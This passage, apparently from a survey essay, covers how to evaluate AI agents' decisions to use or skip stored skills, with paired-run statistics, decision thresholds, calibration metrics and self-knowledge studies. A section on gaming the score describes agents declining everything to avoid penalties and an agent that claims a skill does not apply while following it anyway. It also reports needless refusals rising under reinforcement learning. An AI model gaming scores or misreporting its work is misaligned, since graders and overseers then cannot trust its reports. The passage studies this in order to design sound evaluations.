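A second experiment used 12 other skills and 240 new questions. The skill did harm on 20 of the questions, and SkillApt loaded it on three of those, while the controller loaded it on 19. Across all 240 questions, SkillApt answered 87.1% correctly, compared with 84.2% for the controller and 82.1% for never loading. The lead over the controller isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), and it came entirely from the medical skills. SkillApt had only one to four past pairs for each of those skills, too few to move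 any score above 0.5, so it never loaded them. This is evidence that leaving skills out by default was a good policy for those calculations, but it is little evidence of what SkillApt can learn from pairs.

In an earlier test on 111 tasks, a keyword search chose the candidate skill from a library of 26,262. The success rate was 83.8% both when the top result was always loaded and when SkillApt decided whether to load it, although SkillApt loaded a skill in only 31.5% of cases. Giving the model the correct skill every time raised success to 88.3%, so loading skills selectively did not make up for poor search results.

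Guo and colleagues also ran 54 small software repairs in a real agent environment. With the skills, median token use fell by 18% for one kind of repair and 31% for the other. Token use varied widely between repeats, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a reduction is plausible. A good procedure can save the agent a lot of exploration in a long task, while for a short question it mostly adds reading.

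### A plausible wrong skill

In this work, a study of 199 questions in logic, medicine and mathematics comes closest to a near-miss test. The model answered each question with no skill, with the correct skill and with a plausible wrong skill. The wrong skill was the one ranked highest in a keyword search, excluding the correct skill.

| | No skill | Correct skill | Plausible wrong skill |
|---|---|---|---|
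| Success | 81.4% | 83.4% | 78.4% |
| Skill helped | | 13 | 6 |
| Skill did harm | | 9 | 12 |
| Same result at higher cost | | 142 | 169 |
| Same result at similar or lower cost | | 35 | 12 |

The wrong skill usually wasted effort, measured here as the average relative change in tokens, time and tool calls. When Guo and colleagues counted tokens alone, all 181 ties under the wrong skill used more than having no skill. The wrong skill also took the place of a useful one on eight questions, where the model failed with no skill and with the wrong skill but succeeded with the correct one.

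The wrong skill's 12 apparent harms need a closer look, because the correct skill also appeared to do harm on nine questions. Guo and colleagues reran the 12 questions twice more in each condition, and the wrong skill still did worse on six. This doesn't establish a true rate of 6 in 199, because they reran none of the other questions, and the wrong skill may harm some of those only some of the time. They also didn't rerun the nine questions that the correct skill appeared to harm, so we can't tell from the study how much more harmful the wrong skill was.

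*Skill or Skip?* (2026), which also compared runs with and without skills, found that even the skills that made results worse looked relevant to the task, so topic alone would not have identified them.

### Two runs can differ by chance

SkillApt's evidence comes from one run per condition, and an agent's results vary even when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The gap in success rate between the best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model always choose the most likely next word, did not remove the variation.

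A single pair can therefore show harm where there is none. In *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer screen, skills seemed to lower one model's score on a group of tasks because it failed one more task with them than without. Two reruns did not reproduce the loss. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) found lower overall scores with the skill in 87 of 947 pairs, but some losses came from technical faults, such as a run that produced nothing to score.

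Chance also makes it hard to say how many tasks a skill harms. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) compared nine skill libraries with no skills on two sets of office tasks, running each condition once. In 553 pairs of runs, the agent failed without the skills and succeeded with them, and in 324 it did the reverse. These 324 cases can't all be assumed to be harms, because even a skill with no effect would produce some, as Zhang (2026) points out in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*. If an agent passes a task with probability μ₀ without the skill and μ₁ with it, two independent runs, one in each condition, will show an apparent harm with probability μ₀(1 − μ₁). If the agent passes nine times in ten with or without the skill, that probability is 9%. The 324 apparent harms are 7.4% of Tank and Nama's pairs.

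Repeating each task a few times doesn't solve the problem if the tester just counts the tasks with a lower average with the skill than without it. Zhang calculates that if an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task in both conditions, three runs per condition will make the skill seem harmful on about 34% of tasks. Adding more tasks makes that wrong figure look more stable but doesn't correct it. One safeguard is to run the condition without the skill twice and see how often identical runs disagree. *The Replay Gap* (2026), a study of switching models in the middle of a task, included such reruns with the same model. One model's reruns took a different path at least 90% of the time, yet none of the study's 359 reruns changed between success and failure. Testers evidently have to measure the noise for each set of tasks.

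Traces can provide evidence that the counts lack. Tank and Nama read the traces for the 81 apparent harms on questions about financial documents. In 59 of them, the agent opened a skill and then used the wrong table, date or definition, although it had read the document correctly without the skill. In another 14, the agent never opened a skill, but a description in its instructions seemed to have changed what it did. A tester therefore has to decide whether "without" means removing the whole skill, which measures the effect of having it installed, or keeping the description and withholding only the file, which measures the effect of opening it.

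Installing the skill and looking only at the pairs in which the agent opened it can give a misleading estimate of the skill's effect, because the agent chooses when to open a file and the choice may depend on how the run is going. In an extreme example from Zhang, the skill has no effect, the agent succeeds half the time, and it opens the skill only in runs that are going to succeed. Those runs succeed 100% of the time and their independent partners 50%, so the skill appears to add 50 points. Skill-Use's comparison of 779 runs in which the agent had opened the skill has this weakness. SkillApt avoids it because Guo and colleagues put the skill's text in the context themselves.

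When a library holds many skills that affect one another, a tester can hide skills at random. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) does this over many runs and compares the average result of runs with a given skill to the average of runs without it.

### How many pairs it takes to detect harm

The usual test for paired results is McNemar's, which uses only discordant pairs, those whose results differ between the two runs. If the skill has no overall effect, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour either condition. The exact version calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

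With the plausible wrong skill there were 18 discordant pairs, 12 harmful and six helpful. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

*p* = 2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + … + C(18,6)] / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 31,180 / 262,144 = 0.238,

where C(18,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of 18. A result like this would turn up about one time in four if the skill had no effect on average. Even in the clearest possible case, where every discordant pair is harmful, five pairs give *p* = 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.063 and six give 0.031. A tester therefore needs at least six harmful pairs to reach the usual 5% level.

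The number of tasks to plan for follows from a formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, recommends. If the skill harms a share *h* of tasks and helps a share *g*, then an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level requires about

*N* = 7.85 × [*h* + *g* − (*h* − *g*)²] / (*h* − *g*)²

tasks. With *h* = 6% and *g* = 3%, close to the rates for the wrong skill, *N* is about 780, nearly four times the size of that study. A skill that harms 1% of tasks and helps none also needs about 780. If chance adds another 1% of discordant pairs in each direction, the number rises to about 2,350.

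This test will miss some harm however large the sample, because it measures only the net effect, as an average gain does. Help on ordinary orders can cancel out harm on warranty orders. If the designer has marked the warranty orders in advance, the tester can analyse them separately.

Without such labels, the tester has to repeat individual tasks. Suppose the agent always succeeds on a task without the skill and always fails with it. Fisher's exact test, which compares two small groups of results, gives *p* = 0.10 after three runs in each condition and 0.029 after four. But a tester who checks 199 tasks at the 5% level will find some false alarms. Dividing that level by 199 to allow for this raises the minimum to eight runs per task in each condition, or 3,184 runs in all. Most tasks are less clear-cut and would need more runs.

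Tank and Nama found that five of their 18 comparisons were statistically significant before they corrected for the number of tests, and three were afterwards. All three involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheet tasks.

### An answer that changes with the model

Critics can object that a label obtained by comparing runs with and without the skill describes the model as much as the skill. A weak model may miss the 30-day limit without the refund-approval skill, while a strong one finds it in the shop's policy unaided. The skill would then be labeled as applying to a toaster order for the weak model but not for the strong one, and a change in token prices could also reverse a label.

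How much a skill helps depends on the model. Huang and colleagues gave one spreadsheet skill to six models, and the gains ranged from 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. Guo and colleagues repeated half of their main experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 17 of the 80 test questions, it was better to load the skill for one model but not for the other. SkillApt raised Claude's success rate from 65% to 70%, which could be chance, and it loaded the skill on all five questions where the skill made Claude's results worse.

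Weak models do not always gain the most from skills, because they may be unable to carry out the procedure. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) examined runs in which weak models failed despite having a skill, and found that 86% broke a requirement stated in the skill. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, GPT-5.5 gained more from skills than the much weaker Qwen3.5-27B in all three harnesses tested. On one task in that study, drawing up an exam timetable, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in all three runs without skills, once by a simple search method. With skills that recommended integer programming, a more demanding technique, it ran out of time in all three. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills in the same harness. In one run, its solver was also cut off, but it switched to a simpler method that the task allowed.

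The same study found that on 32 of 87 tasks, skills raised success in some combinations of model and harness and lowered it in others. That figure probably overstates the disagreement. With nine combinations and three runs per condition, a task that every agent passes half the time would show both a gain and a loss about 95% of the time, even if the skill did nothing. *SkillEval* (2026) found more agreement when it ranked tasks by how much skills helped each combination. For 103 of 153 pairs of combinations, the two rankings agreed on which of two tasks gained more in over 70% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. However, it left out comparisons between tasks with similar gains, which are the most likely to produce disagreement.

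Defenders of the third view can accept this dependence, because deployment decisions depend on the same things. The shop runs one model in one harness and wants to know whether loading refund-approval will help that agent with tomorrow's orders. *SWE-Skills-Bench* likewise treats a skill's usefulness as relative to what an agent would do by default. If the stronger model can already handle toasters without help, giving it the file is a waste, however sound the procedure.

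When the shop changes its model, the old evidence no longer applies and it has to collect new pairs. At SkillApt's rate of 12 pairs per skill, with two runs per pair, a library of 200 skills needs 4,800 runs. The shop can't both pay and withhold a refund on the same live order, so it also needs a realistic copy of its systems for these runs.

Comparing a pair of runs can also fail to detect a misapplication. Suppose a weak model follows refund-approval and refunds the kettle, and also refunds it in the run without the skill. Both results are wrong, so the measured marginal utility is zero, even though the agent used the skill outside its scope. It is also zero if a strong model misapplies the skill but recovers, because both results are then right. In both cases, the error can be detected only from a record of the agent's choice.

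## How to score a decision to use or decline

A fourth group of researchers scores the agent's choice itself and sets a penalty for each kind of error, and these penalties can differ. If the agent doesn't open refund-approval on an ordinary toaster order, the shop may lose a few minutes of a supervisor's time, but if the agent follows it on the kettle order, the shop pays a refund it did not owe.

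This view uses the paired runs and scope labels from the other views as evidence. Declining the artifact and declining the task are separate choices, each with its own rule.

### When to use the artifact

Let *p*₁ be the agent's probability of success on a task with the skill, and *p*₀ its probability without it. If a success is worth *V* and using the skill costs *c* in tokens and time, the agent should use the skill when

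*V*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *c*.

Only the difference between the chance of success with the skill and without it matters. A skill that raises the chance from 10% to 30% may be worth using even though the agent will probably still fail, while a skill that lowers it from 97% to 95% is not.

*When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) applies this rule in a system called SkillDelta, which averages the gains seen on similar past tasks to predict the gain on a new one. It uses the skill if the prediction exceeds a threshold η, so at η = 0 any predicted gain is enough. The paper compares this policy with always using the skill and never using it, on both task success and token use. These are the right baselines because neither requires judging whether the skill will help on a given task.

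An agent may have no good estimate of *p*₁ and *p*₀ but some idea of the probability *q* that the skill applies. Suppose that the skill gains *g* on average where it applies and loses *h* where it doesn't, with *g*, *h* and *c* in the same units. The expected gain is *qg* − (1 − *q*)*h*, so the agent should use the skill when

*q* > (*h* + *c*) / (*g* + *h*).

If a correct use gains as much as a misapplication loses, and using the skill itself costs nothing, the threshold is one half. For the shop, a correct use of refund-approval might save $2 of a supervisor's time, and a misapplication might cost $38. The threshold is then 38/40, or 0.95. An agent that is 90% sure the skill applies should decline to use it, or look for a warranty in the order record before deciding.

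Systems decide whether to use a skill at different points. SkillApt decides after a search has proposed a skill, while *SkillBrowser* (2026) decides before the search, so an agent that needs no help can skip it. *Skill or Skip?* trains agents that can call a skill at any step, so they face the decision many times in one run. A tester has to specify which of these decisions a score covers and give credit for a decision to use no skill. *SkillBrowser* points out that Skill-Gate, which learns to choose from a visible list of skills, has a selection objective that gives no direct credit for that decision.

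### When to answer at all

The rule for attempting the task depends on the probability of being right, whatever method the agent uses. Give the agent 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining the task and −*k* for a wrong answer. If it is right with probability *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is above zero when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). Calling that threshold *t* and solving for *k* gives the penalty

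*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose stating this rule in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks, so that a model has the threshold before it answers. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Ordinary right-or-wrong marking corresponds to *t* = 0, where a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

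In 1970 C. K. Chow derived this rule for when a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, should refuse to choose. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) restates his result with a penalty of 1 for an error, λ for a refusal and 0 for a correct choice. If the choice is correct with probability *p*, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the program should answer when *p* is at least 1 − λ. Chow's penalties are equivalent to the points above on a different scale. Subtracting those points from 1 gives penalties of 0 for a right answer, 1 for declining and 1/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Multiplying these by 1 − *t* gives 0, 1 − *t* and 1, which are Chow's penalties with λ = 1 − *t*.

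The two rules can give different answers on the same order. With the penalty in place, the expected score for answering simplifies to (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). Suppose the shop sets *t* at 0.9 and the skill costs almost nothing to use:

| Order | Chance of success without the skill | Chance with the skill | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 0.97 | 0.96 | Handle it without the skill |
| Subscription | 0.85 | 0.95 | Handle it with the skill |
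| Parcel damaged abroad | 0.40 | 0.60 | Pass it to a colleague |

The skill helps most on the damaged parcel, but even with it the agent is too likely to be wrong. On the toaster order, the agent would be confident enough to answer with the skill but should still not use it. An agent that decided whether to open the skill based on its confidence in the final answer would mistakenly open it for the toaster order.

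Scoring every decision to decline as zero is a simplification, because the colleague who takes over may be excellent or overworked. Lin and colleagues describe an extension called learning to defer, in which the agent hands over a task when its own expected loss exceeds the colleague's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. Timing also matters, because handing over the kettle order can save the money only if it happens before the refund goes out.

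Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does, which varies with the application and its users, so they use thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary but stated openly. Stating the threshold lets a model adjust to it, so one model can be the best at every threshold. Otherwise, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on a threshold that neither was given. A shop that tests its own agent can set penalties more accurately than a public benchmark can, since it can look up what a wrong refund costs.

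### How the mix of tasks changes the ranking

Suppose that repeated paired runs have given these success rates for one artifact:

| | With the artifact | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable tasks | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Inapplicable tasks | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A selective agent uses the artifact on 80% of the applicable tasks and 30% of the inapplicable ones. If its choices within each group are unrelated to task difficulty, its success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 on applicable tasks and 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61 on inapplicable ones. On 60 applicable and 40 inapplicable tasks, it solves 60 × 0.84 + 40 × 0.61 = 74.8 on average.

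| Policy | Solved, 60 applicable and 40 not | Solved, 90 applicable and 10 not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use | 70 | 85 | 0.50 |
| Never use | 64 | 61 | 0.50 |
| Selective agent | 74.8 | 81.7 | 0.75 |
| Perfect choice | 82 | 88 | 1.00 |

In the first mix, the selective agent scores higher than a policy of always using the artifact. In the second, it scores lower, with the same agent and artifact. Always using the artifact becomes the better policy when applicable tasks make up more than seven-ninths of the total, about 78%. Below about 27%, never using it is better than either.

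The error counts explain this. Each missed use or misapplication lowers the chance of success by 0.3 here. In the first mix, the selective agent makes 12 errors of each kind, so it expects 24 × 0.3 = 7.2 fewer successes than perfect choice would give. In the second mix, it misses 18 uses and misapplies the artifact three times, for 21 errors in total, while an agent that always uses the artifact makes only ten.

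The constant user's ten errors are all misapplications, but misapplications and missed uses count the same in a success rate. If the penalty is *m* for a missed use and *f* for a misapplication, the selective agent's total penalty is 18*m* + 3*f* and the constant user's is 10*f*. The selective agent does better when *f* is more than 18/7, or about 2.6, times *m*. In the shop, a misapplication costs $38 and a missed use costs $2, a ratio of 19, so the selective agent would do much better.

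Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of two rates: the share of applicable tasks on which the agent uses the artifact, and the share of inapplicable tasks on which it declines to use it (the avoidance score). The selective agent's balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75 whatever the mix of applicable and inapplicable tasks, so the measure is useful for comparing agents tested on different suites.

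That stability also limits it. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, so in the 90-to-10 mix it prices one misapplication at nine missed uses. A shop may or may not agree with that price. It is more useful to report the two rates separately, because a reader can then work out the average loss for their own mix and prices:

loss per task = *xm*(1 − *u*₁) + (1 − *x*)*fu*₀,

where *x* is the share of applicable tasks, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ are the rates of use on applicable and inapplicable tasks.

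### Coverage and selective risk

When the agent is choosing whether to answer, researchers usually report two other figures: coverage, the share of tasks it attempts, and selective risk, the share of those attempts that fail.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 orders and gets 80 right, for a coverage of 100% and a risk of 20%. If it instead declines the 30 orders it is least sure of and gets 63 of the other 70 right, coverage falls to 70% and risk to 10%. The agent would have got 17 of the 30 declined orders right, or 57%, so declining them is an improvement only if the threshold *t* is above 0.57. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend looking at risk over the whole range of coverage instead of at one point.

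Coverage and risk fit less well when the agent declines only the artifact, because it still attempts the task. In the 60-to-40 mix, the selective agent uses the artifact on 60 tasks and solves 48 of them, for a coverage of 60% and a risk of 20%. But it also attempts the other 40 tasks without the artifact and solves 26.8 of those. Reporting only coverage and risk would omit these successes, which are more than a third of the agent's total.

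### A calibrated probability and a good decision

Both rules use the agent's probabilities, so it matters whether these are accurate. The agent's forecasts are calibrated if it is right on 70% of the tasks to which it gives a probability of 70%, and likewise for every other value.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The tester sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compares the average forecast in each bin with what happened:

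ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) |outcomeₘ − forecastₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of forecasts in bin *m*, *n* is the total, and the outcome is the share of the bin's tasks on which the predicted event occurred. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each forecast *c* and its outcome *y*, which is 1 or 0:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Lower is better for both. A third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the forecasts. It is the chance that a random task where the event happened received a higher forecast than a random task where it didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the ordering is perfect.

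Two hypothetical agents show how far these can differ. For each of the 60 applicable and 40 inapplicable tasks above, each agent forecasts the probability that the artifact applies, and uses the artifact if that probability is over one half.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every task | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 70 |
| 0.6 on applicable tasks, 0.4 on the others | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1 | 82 |

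The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but it always uses the artifact because it can't tell one task from another. The second agent makes every decision correctly but is badly calibrated, because the artifact always applies to the tasks the agent rates at 60% and never to those it rates at 40%.

Calibration matters when the threshold changes. If it rises to 0.95, as with the shop's refunds, the second agent stops using the artifact, although it could have used it safely on 60 tasks. A tester can fix this by mapping the agent's forecasts to better calibrated ones. Remapping can't help the first agent, because its forecasts don't distinguish the tasks where the artifact is safe to use from the others. A yes-or-no score at one threshold shows how good the decisions are at that threshold, while calibration and AUROC together show whether the agent could adapt to another.

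### Separate figures for each distance

An agent can look calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated at every distance from the training domain. Suppose it forecasts a 70% chance of success on each of 100 orders, then gets 90% of the 50 near orders right and 50% of the 50 far ones. The pooled success rate is 70%, so the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though the forecast is off by 20 percentage points in each group.

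The resulting decisions are poor in both groups. At *t* = 0.8 the agent declines the near orders, though attempting them would have earned an average of (0.9 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.5 points each. At *t* = 0.6 it attempts the far orders and loses an average of 0.25 points on each. Stored procedures are also least tested on far transfer, so a pooled figure hides the errors that a graded suite is meant to expose.

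Lin and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in real runs, with estimates grouped by step instead of distance. An agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one article, and at each step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. Its estimates were 16.6 points too low at the first step and 32.0 points too high by the sixth. The pooled calibration error was 0.125. Fitting one correction curve to all the steps together cut the pooled error to 0.028, which looks close to perfect, but barely changed the late overconfidence.

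When ECE is reported for each group, small groups tend to look worse, because ECE counts chance differences in either direction as error and these differences are larger with fewer tasks. In a simulation with the same group sizes, a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step typically had an ECE in its worst group 2.2 times its pooled ECE. The signed gap, which is the average forecast minus the success rate, is more reliable with few tasks and shows the direction of the error. Since the far groups in a suite are often the smallest, testers should report the signed gap and the number of tasks at each distance.

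### What agents know about their own chances

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested decisions under almost exactly the scoring rule above with *t* = 0.5. They offered models contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and declining cost nothing. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts and could see the results of its earlier contracts. The models could do half of the tasks, so accepting everything and declining everything both earned zero on average, while accepting only the tasks they could do would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

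All the models overestimated their chances, and their poor decisions came mostly from this error. Their choices were still consistent with their own estimates. For a given level of winnings so far, a cut-off on the stated probability correctly predicted nearly every decision.

Experience helped some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, although its stated probabilities fell only a little and it became no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. In effect, it made better decisions from much the same forecasts by requiring a higher stated probability before accepting. GPT 4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and earned about nothing. Some of the caution may come from the instructions to decline any contract a model was not confident about.

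In two further experiments, Barkan and colleagues asked models only to predict their own success. On 1,140 Python tasks, every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. On 499 software repairs, ten models gave a new estimate after each tool call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the rest. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates may not hold for current ones.

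Another approach scores the decision against the evidence the agent has gathered. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined agents that search for information and then answer a question. The researchers rated the evidence at each turn for clarity and sufficiency. In their scheme, the ideal agent answers if and only if its evidence is both clear and sufficient. People labelled 190 traces, and a language model that agreed with them fairly well labelled 28,493 more from seven sets of questions.

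| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but did not answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Base model with examples in its prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, was associated with far fewer premature answers but nearly three times as many needless refusals. The combined error in the last column hardly changed, so the separate columns for the two errors are more informative.

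The agents stated no probabilities, so calibration here means something different than it does for a forecast. The ideal policy also conflicts with the penalty rule. The trained agents, which were small models, were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without it. At *t* = 0.5, even the answers with good evidence would lose 0.37 points each on average.

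The most recent evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who repeated their HotpotQA test with a stronger model and ran two other models in ALFWorld, the simulated household, for up to 50 steps. Each gap is the stated probability of success minus the actual success rate.

| Model and task | Success | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.096 | +0.286 |
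| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four were overconfident late in the run, when a warning would be most useful, though Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. The stronger model solved more questions than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated, with a pooled error of 0.248.

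In ALFWorld, the number of steps already taken predicted success better than anything the agents stated, because failing runs tend to go on until the budget runs out. For the Qwen runs, the step count had an AUROC of 0.755, against 0.533 for the model's own forecast. Llama's forecast scored 0.293, worse than guessing, so the runs it was more confident about were more likely to fail. A correction curve brought Llama's calibration error below 0.001, but only by making its forecast nearly the same every time, like that of the first of the two invented agents above.

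Late warnings also helped little. At the step where an ALFWorld agent made its first error, both models stated about 85% confidence in the action. In six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been, but fewer than one in ten succeeded, because the agent had spent its steps undoing the damage.

None of these three studies gave the agents a stored artifact. Barkan and colleagues measured whether agents accept a task, Shao and colleagues measured whether they answer, and Lin and colleagues measured only their forecasts. These results don't show that agents overuse skills. An agent that overestimates *p*₁ and *p*₀ by the same amount still estimates the difference between them correctly and will make the right choice. If it overestimates mainly what it can do alone, it will miss useful skills, and if it overestimates mainly what it can do with help, it will misapply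 them.

The evidence on artifacts comes from experiments such as SkillApt's and from the predicted gains in *When Does a Skill Add Value?*. To test the agent's judgment directly, an evaluator would ask it before each task how likely it is to succeed with the skill and without it, then compare the difference between the two probabilities with the results of paired runs.

### Ways to game the score

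Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Under the penalty rule it scores zero, which can beat the score of a system that attempts answers. At *t* = 0.9, for example, an agent that attempts 100 orders and gets 80 right scores 80 − 20 × 9 = −100. Chow's version, which penalizes each refusal, produces the same ranking because the two scales are equivalent. Reporting coverage beside the score shows when a system has declined everything. For artifacts, the corresponding policy is never to open a skill, which gives a perfect avoidance score but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

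A constant forecast can similarly produce a misleadingly low ECE, but reporting AUROC beside it is enough to catch this. Another check is to run the same tasks several times with different thresholds in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues call the desired pattern behavioral calibration: as the stated penalty rises, the agent should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of its answers right. The same check would work for artifacts. If the instructions raise the penalty for a misapplication from $2 to $38 and the agent opens refund-approval just as often, its choice doesn't depend on any estimate of whether the skill applies.

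An agent can also write that refund-approval does not cover warranties and then carry out the four steps anyway. A grader that relies on the agent's explanation would count this as correctly declining the skill. *SkillCoach* (2026), a system for grading how agents use skills, relies on the log instead. It counts a skill as selected if the agent opened the file or visibly launched the skill, but not if the agent only mentioned its name. It also marks a false trigger when an agent uses a skill on a task that needs none.

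This rule catches an agent that reads the file and follows it while claiming not to. It misses an agent that repeats the procedure from an earlier conversation without opening the file. Like the avoidance score, it also flags a careful agent that reads the file and rejects it. The grader therefore needs a separate record of whether the agent relied on the skill.

When SkillApt declines a skill, the harness keeps the skill's text out of the model's context. A decision to use a skill is less binding, because loading it adds the text but does not make the model comply, as *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* notes.

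## What tells an agent that an artifact does not apply

An agent needs evidence that the refund-approval skill does not apply to the kettle order before it can decline to use the skill. The evidence could come from how closely the order resembles the tasks that produced the skill, from conditions the skill's author wrote into the file, or from a record of how earlier uses turned out. Researchers disagree about which to rely on, and the choice affects what a skill file should contain and what a harness should store.

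### Resemblance to past tasks

Most agents already rely on resemblance to choose skills, since the usual search tool ranks skills by how similar their text is to the request. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) studied when the skills that agents write for themselves help on later tasks. They tested agents on the benchmarks AppWorld (operating nine simulated apps by writing code), OfficeBench (office documents) and KramaBench (data science). The agents wrote skills as they went and received the five stored skills whose descriptions best matched the current work.

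The experiment compared two sizes of skill. A task-level skill covers a whole task from start to finish. For subtask-level skills, the agent divides the task into parts and writes one skill for each part. These are the average success rates over eleven models:

| | No skills | Skills written as text | Skills written as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level agent | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Subtask-level agent | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

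The differences are small, but the advantage of the smaller skills seems to come from the skills themselves. When Feng and colleagues gave the subtask-level skills to the task-level agent, that agent did better on every benchmark than it had with its own skills. This is likely because a smaller skill depends on fewer assumptions. If the shop's agent had stored "find the payment and check for an earlier refund" separately from "approve the refund", the first skill would still be useful on the kettle order, even though applying the second would be wrong.

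To explain the pattern, Feng and colleagues propose a utility score that requires only the text of the skills and the tasks. Let *c*ⱼ be the cosine similarity between a skill *s* and the *j*th of *N* task instructions. The first part of the score is

specificity(*s*) = Pr[maxⱼ *c*ⱼ ≥ cos(*t*ᵢ, *t*ₖ)],

where *t*ᵢ and *t*ₖ are a random pair of tasks. It is near 1 if the skill is closer to its nearest task than two random tasks usually are to each other. The second part is

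abstractness(*s*) = exp(*H*(softmax(*c*/0.1))) / *N*.

The softmax function turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and *H*, the entropy of those shares, measures how evenly they are spread. The exponential of *H* is the effective number of tasks to which the skill is relevant. A skill equally similar to all 100 tasks has an abstractness of 1. A skill with a similarity of 0.8 to one task and 0.2 to the other 99 is effectively relevant to about four tasks, so its abstractness is 0.04. The utility score is specificity times abstractness.

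Feng and colleagues scored each task by the average utility of the skills the agent retrieved for it, then sorted the tasks into ten equal bins. The task-level agent's success rate rose from 14.0% in the lowest bin to 24.5% in the highest, and the subtask-level agent's rose from 22.8% to 31.0%. The rank correlations between utility and success were 0.98 and 0.95, respectively. Neither part of the score alone predicted the subtask-level agent's success, which rose and then fell as either part increased. Feng and colleagues also split the skill library at its median utility and reran the same tasks with each half. The high-utility half gave better results, so the correlation does not arise only because the agent retrieves better skills for easier tasks.

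A correlation of 0.98 over ten bins is little help in predicting how an agent will handle a single order, because averaging within a bin removes most of the differences between tasks. Even in the best bin, the subtask-level agent failed on 69% of tasks. If one order in every hundred fell under a warranty rule, an agent could wrongly refund all of those orders without changing the ranking of the bins.

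The formula also doesn't take the current task as an input. Each skill has one score, based on the whole collection of task descriptions, so refund-approval has the same utility whether the customer bought a toaster or a kettle. If the shop added kettle requests to the collection, the skill's match with them could raise its specificity but not lower it, because they are worded so much like ordinary refund requests. The score may help the shop decide which skills to keep in its library, but the agent can't use it to identify orders where a skill doesn't apply.

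Computing a similarity for each new order does not solve this problem, because embedding distance places the kettle close to the training domain. Search is also least accurate when the alternatives are similar. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, put the right skill for each task in a pool with others and ranked them by embedding. In a pool of five, the top result was right 97.7% of the time when the other skills were random, but 70.5% when they were similar to the right one. In a pool of 100, the figures were 84.1% and 53.4%.

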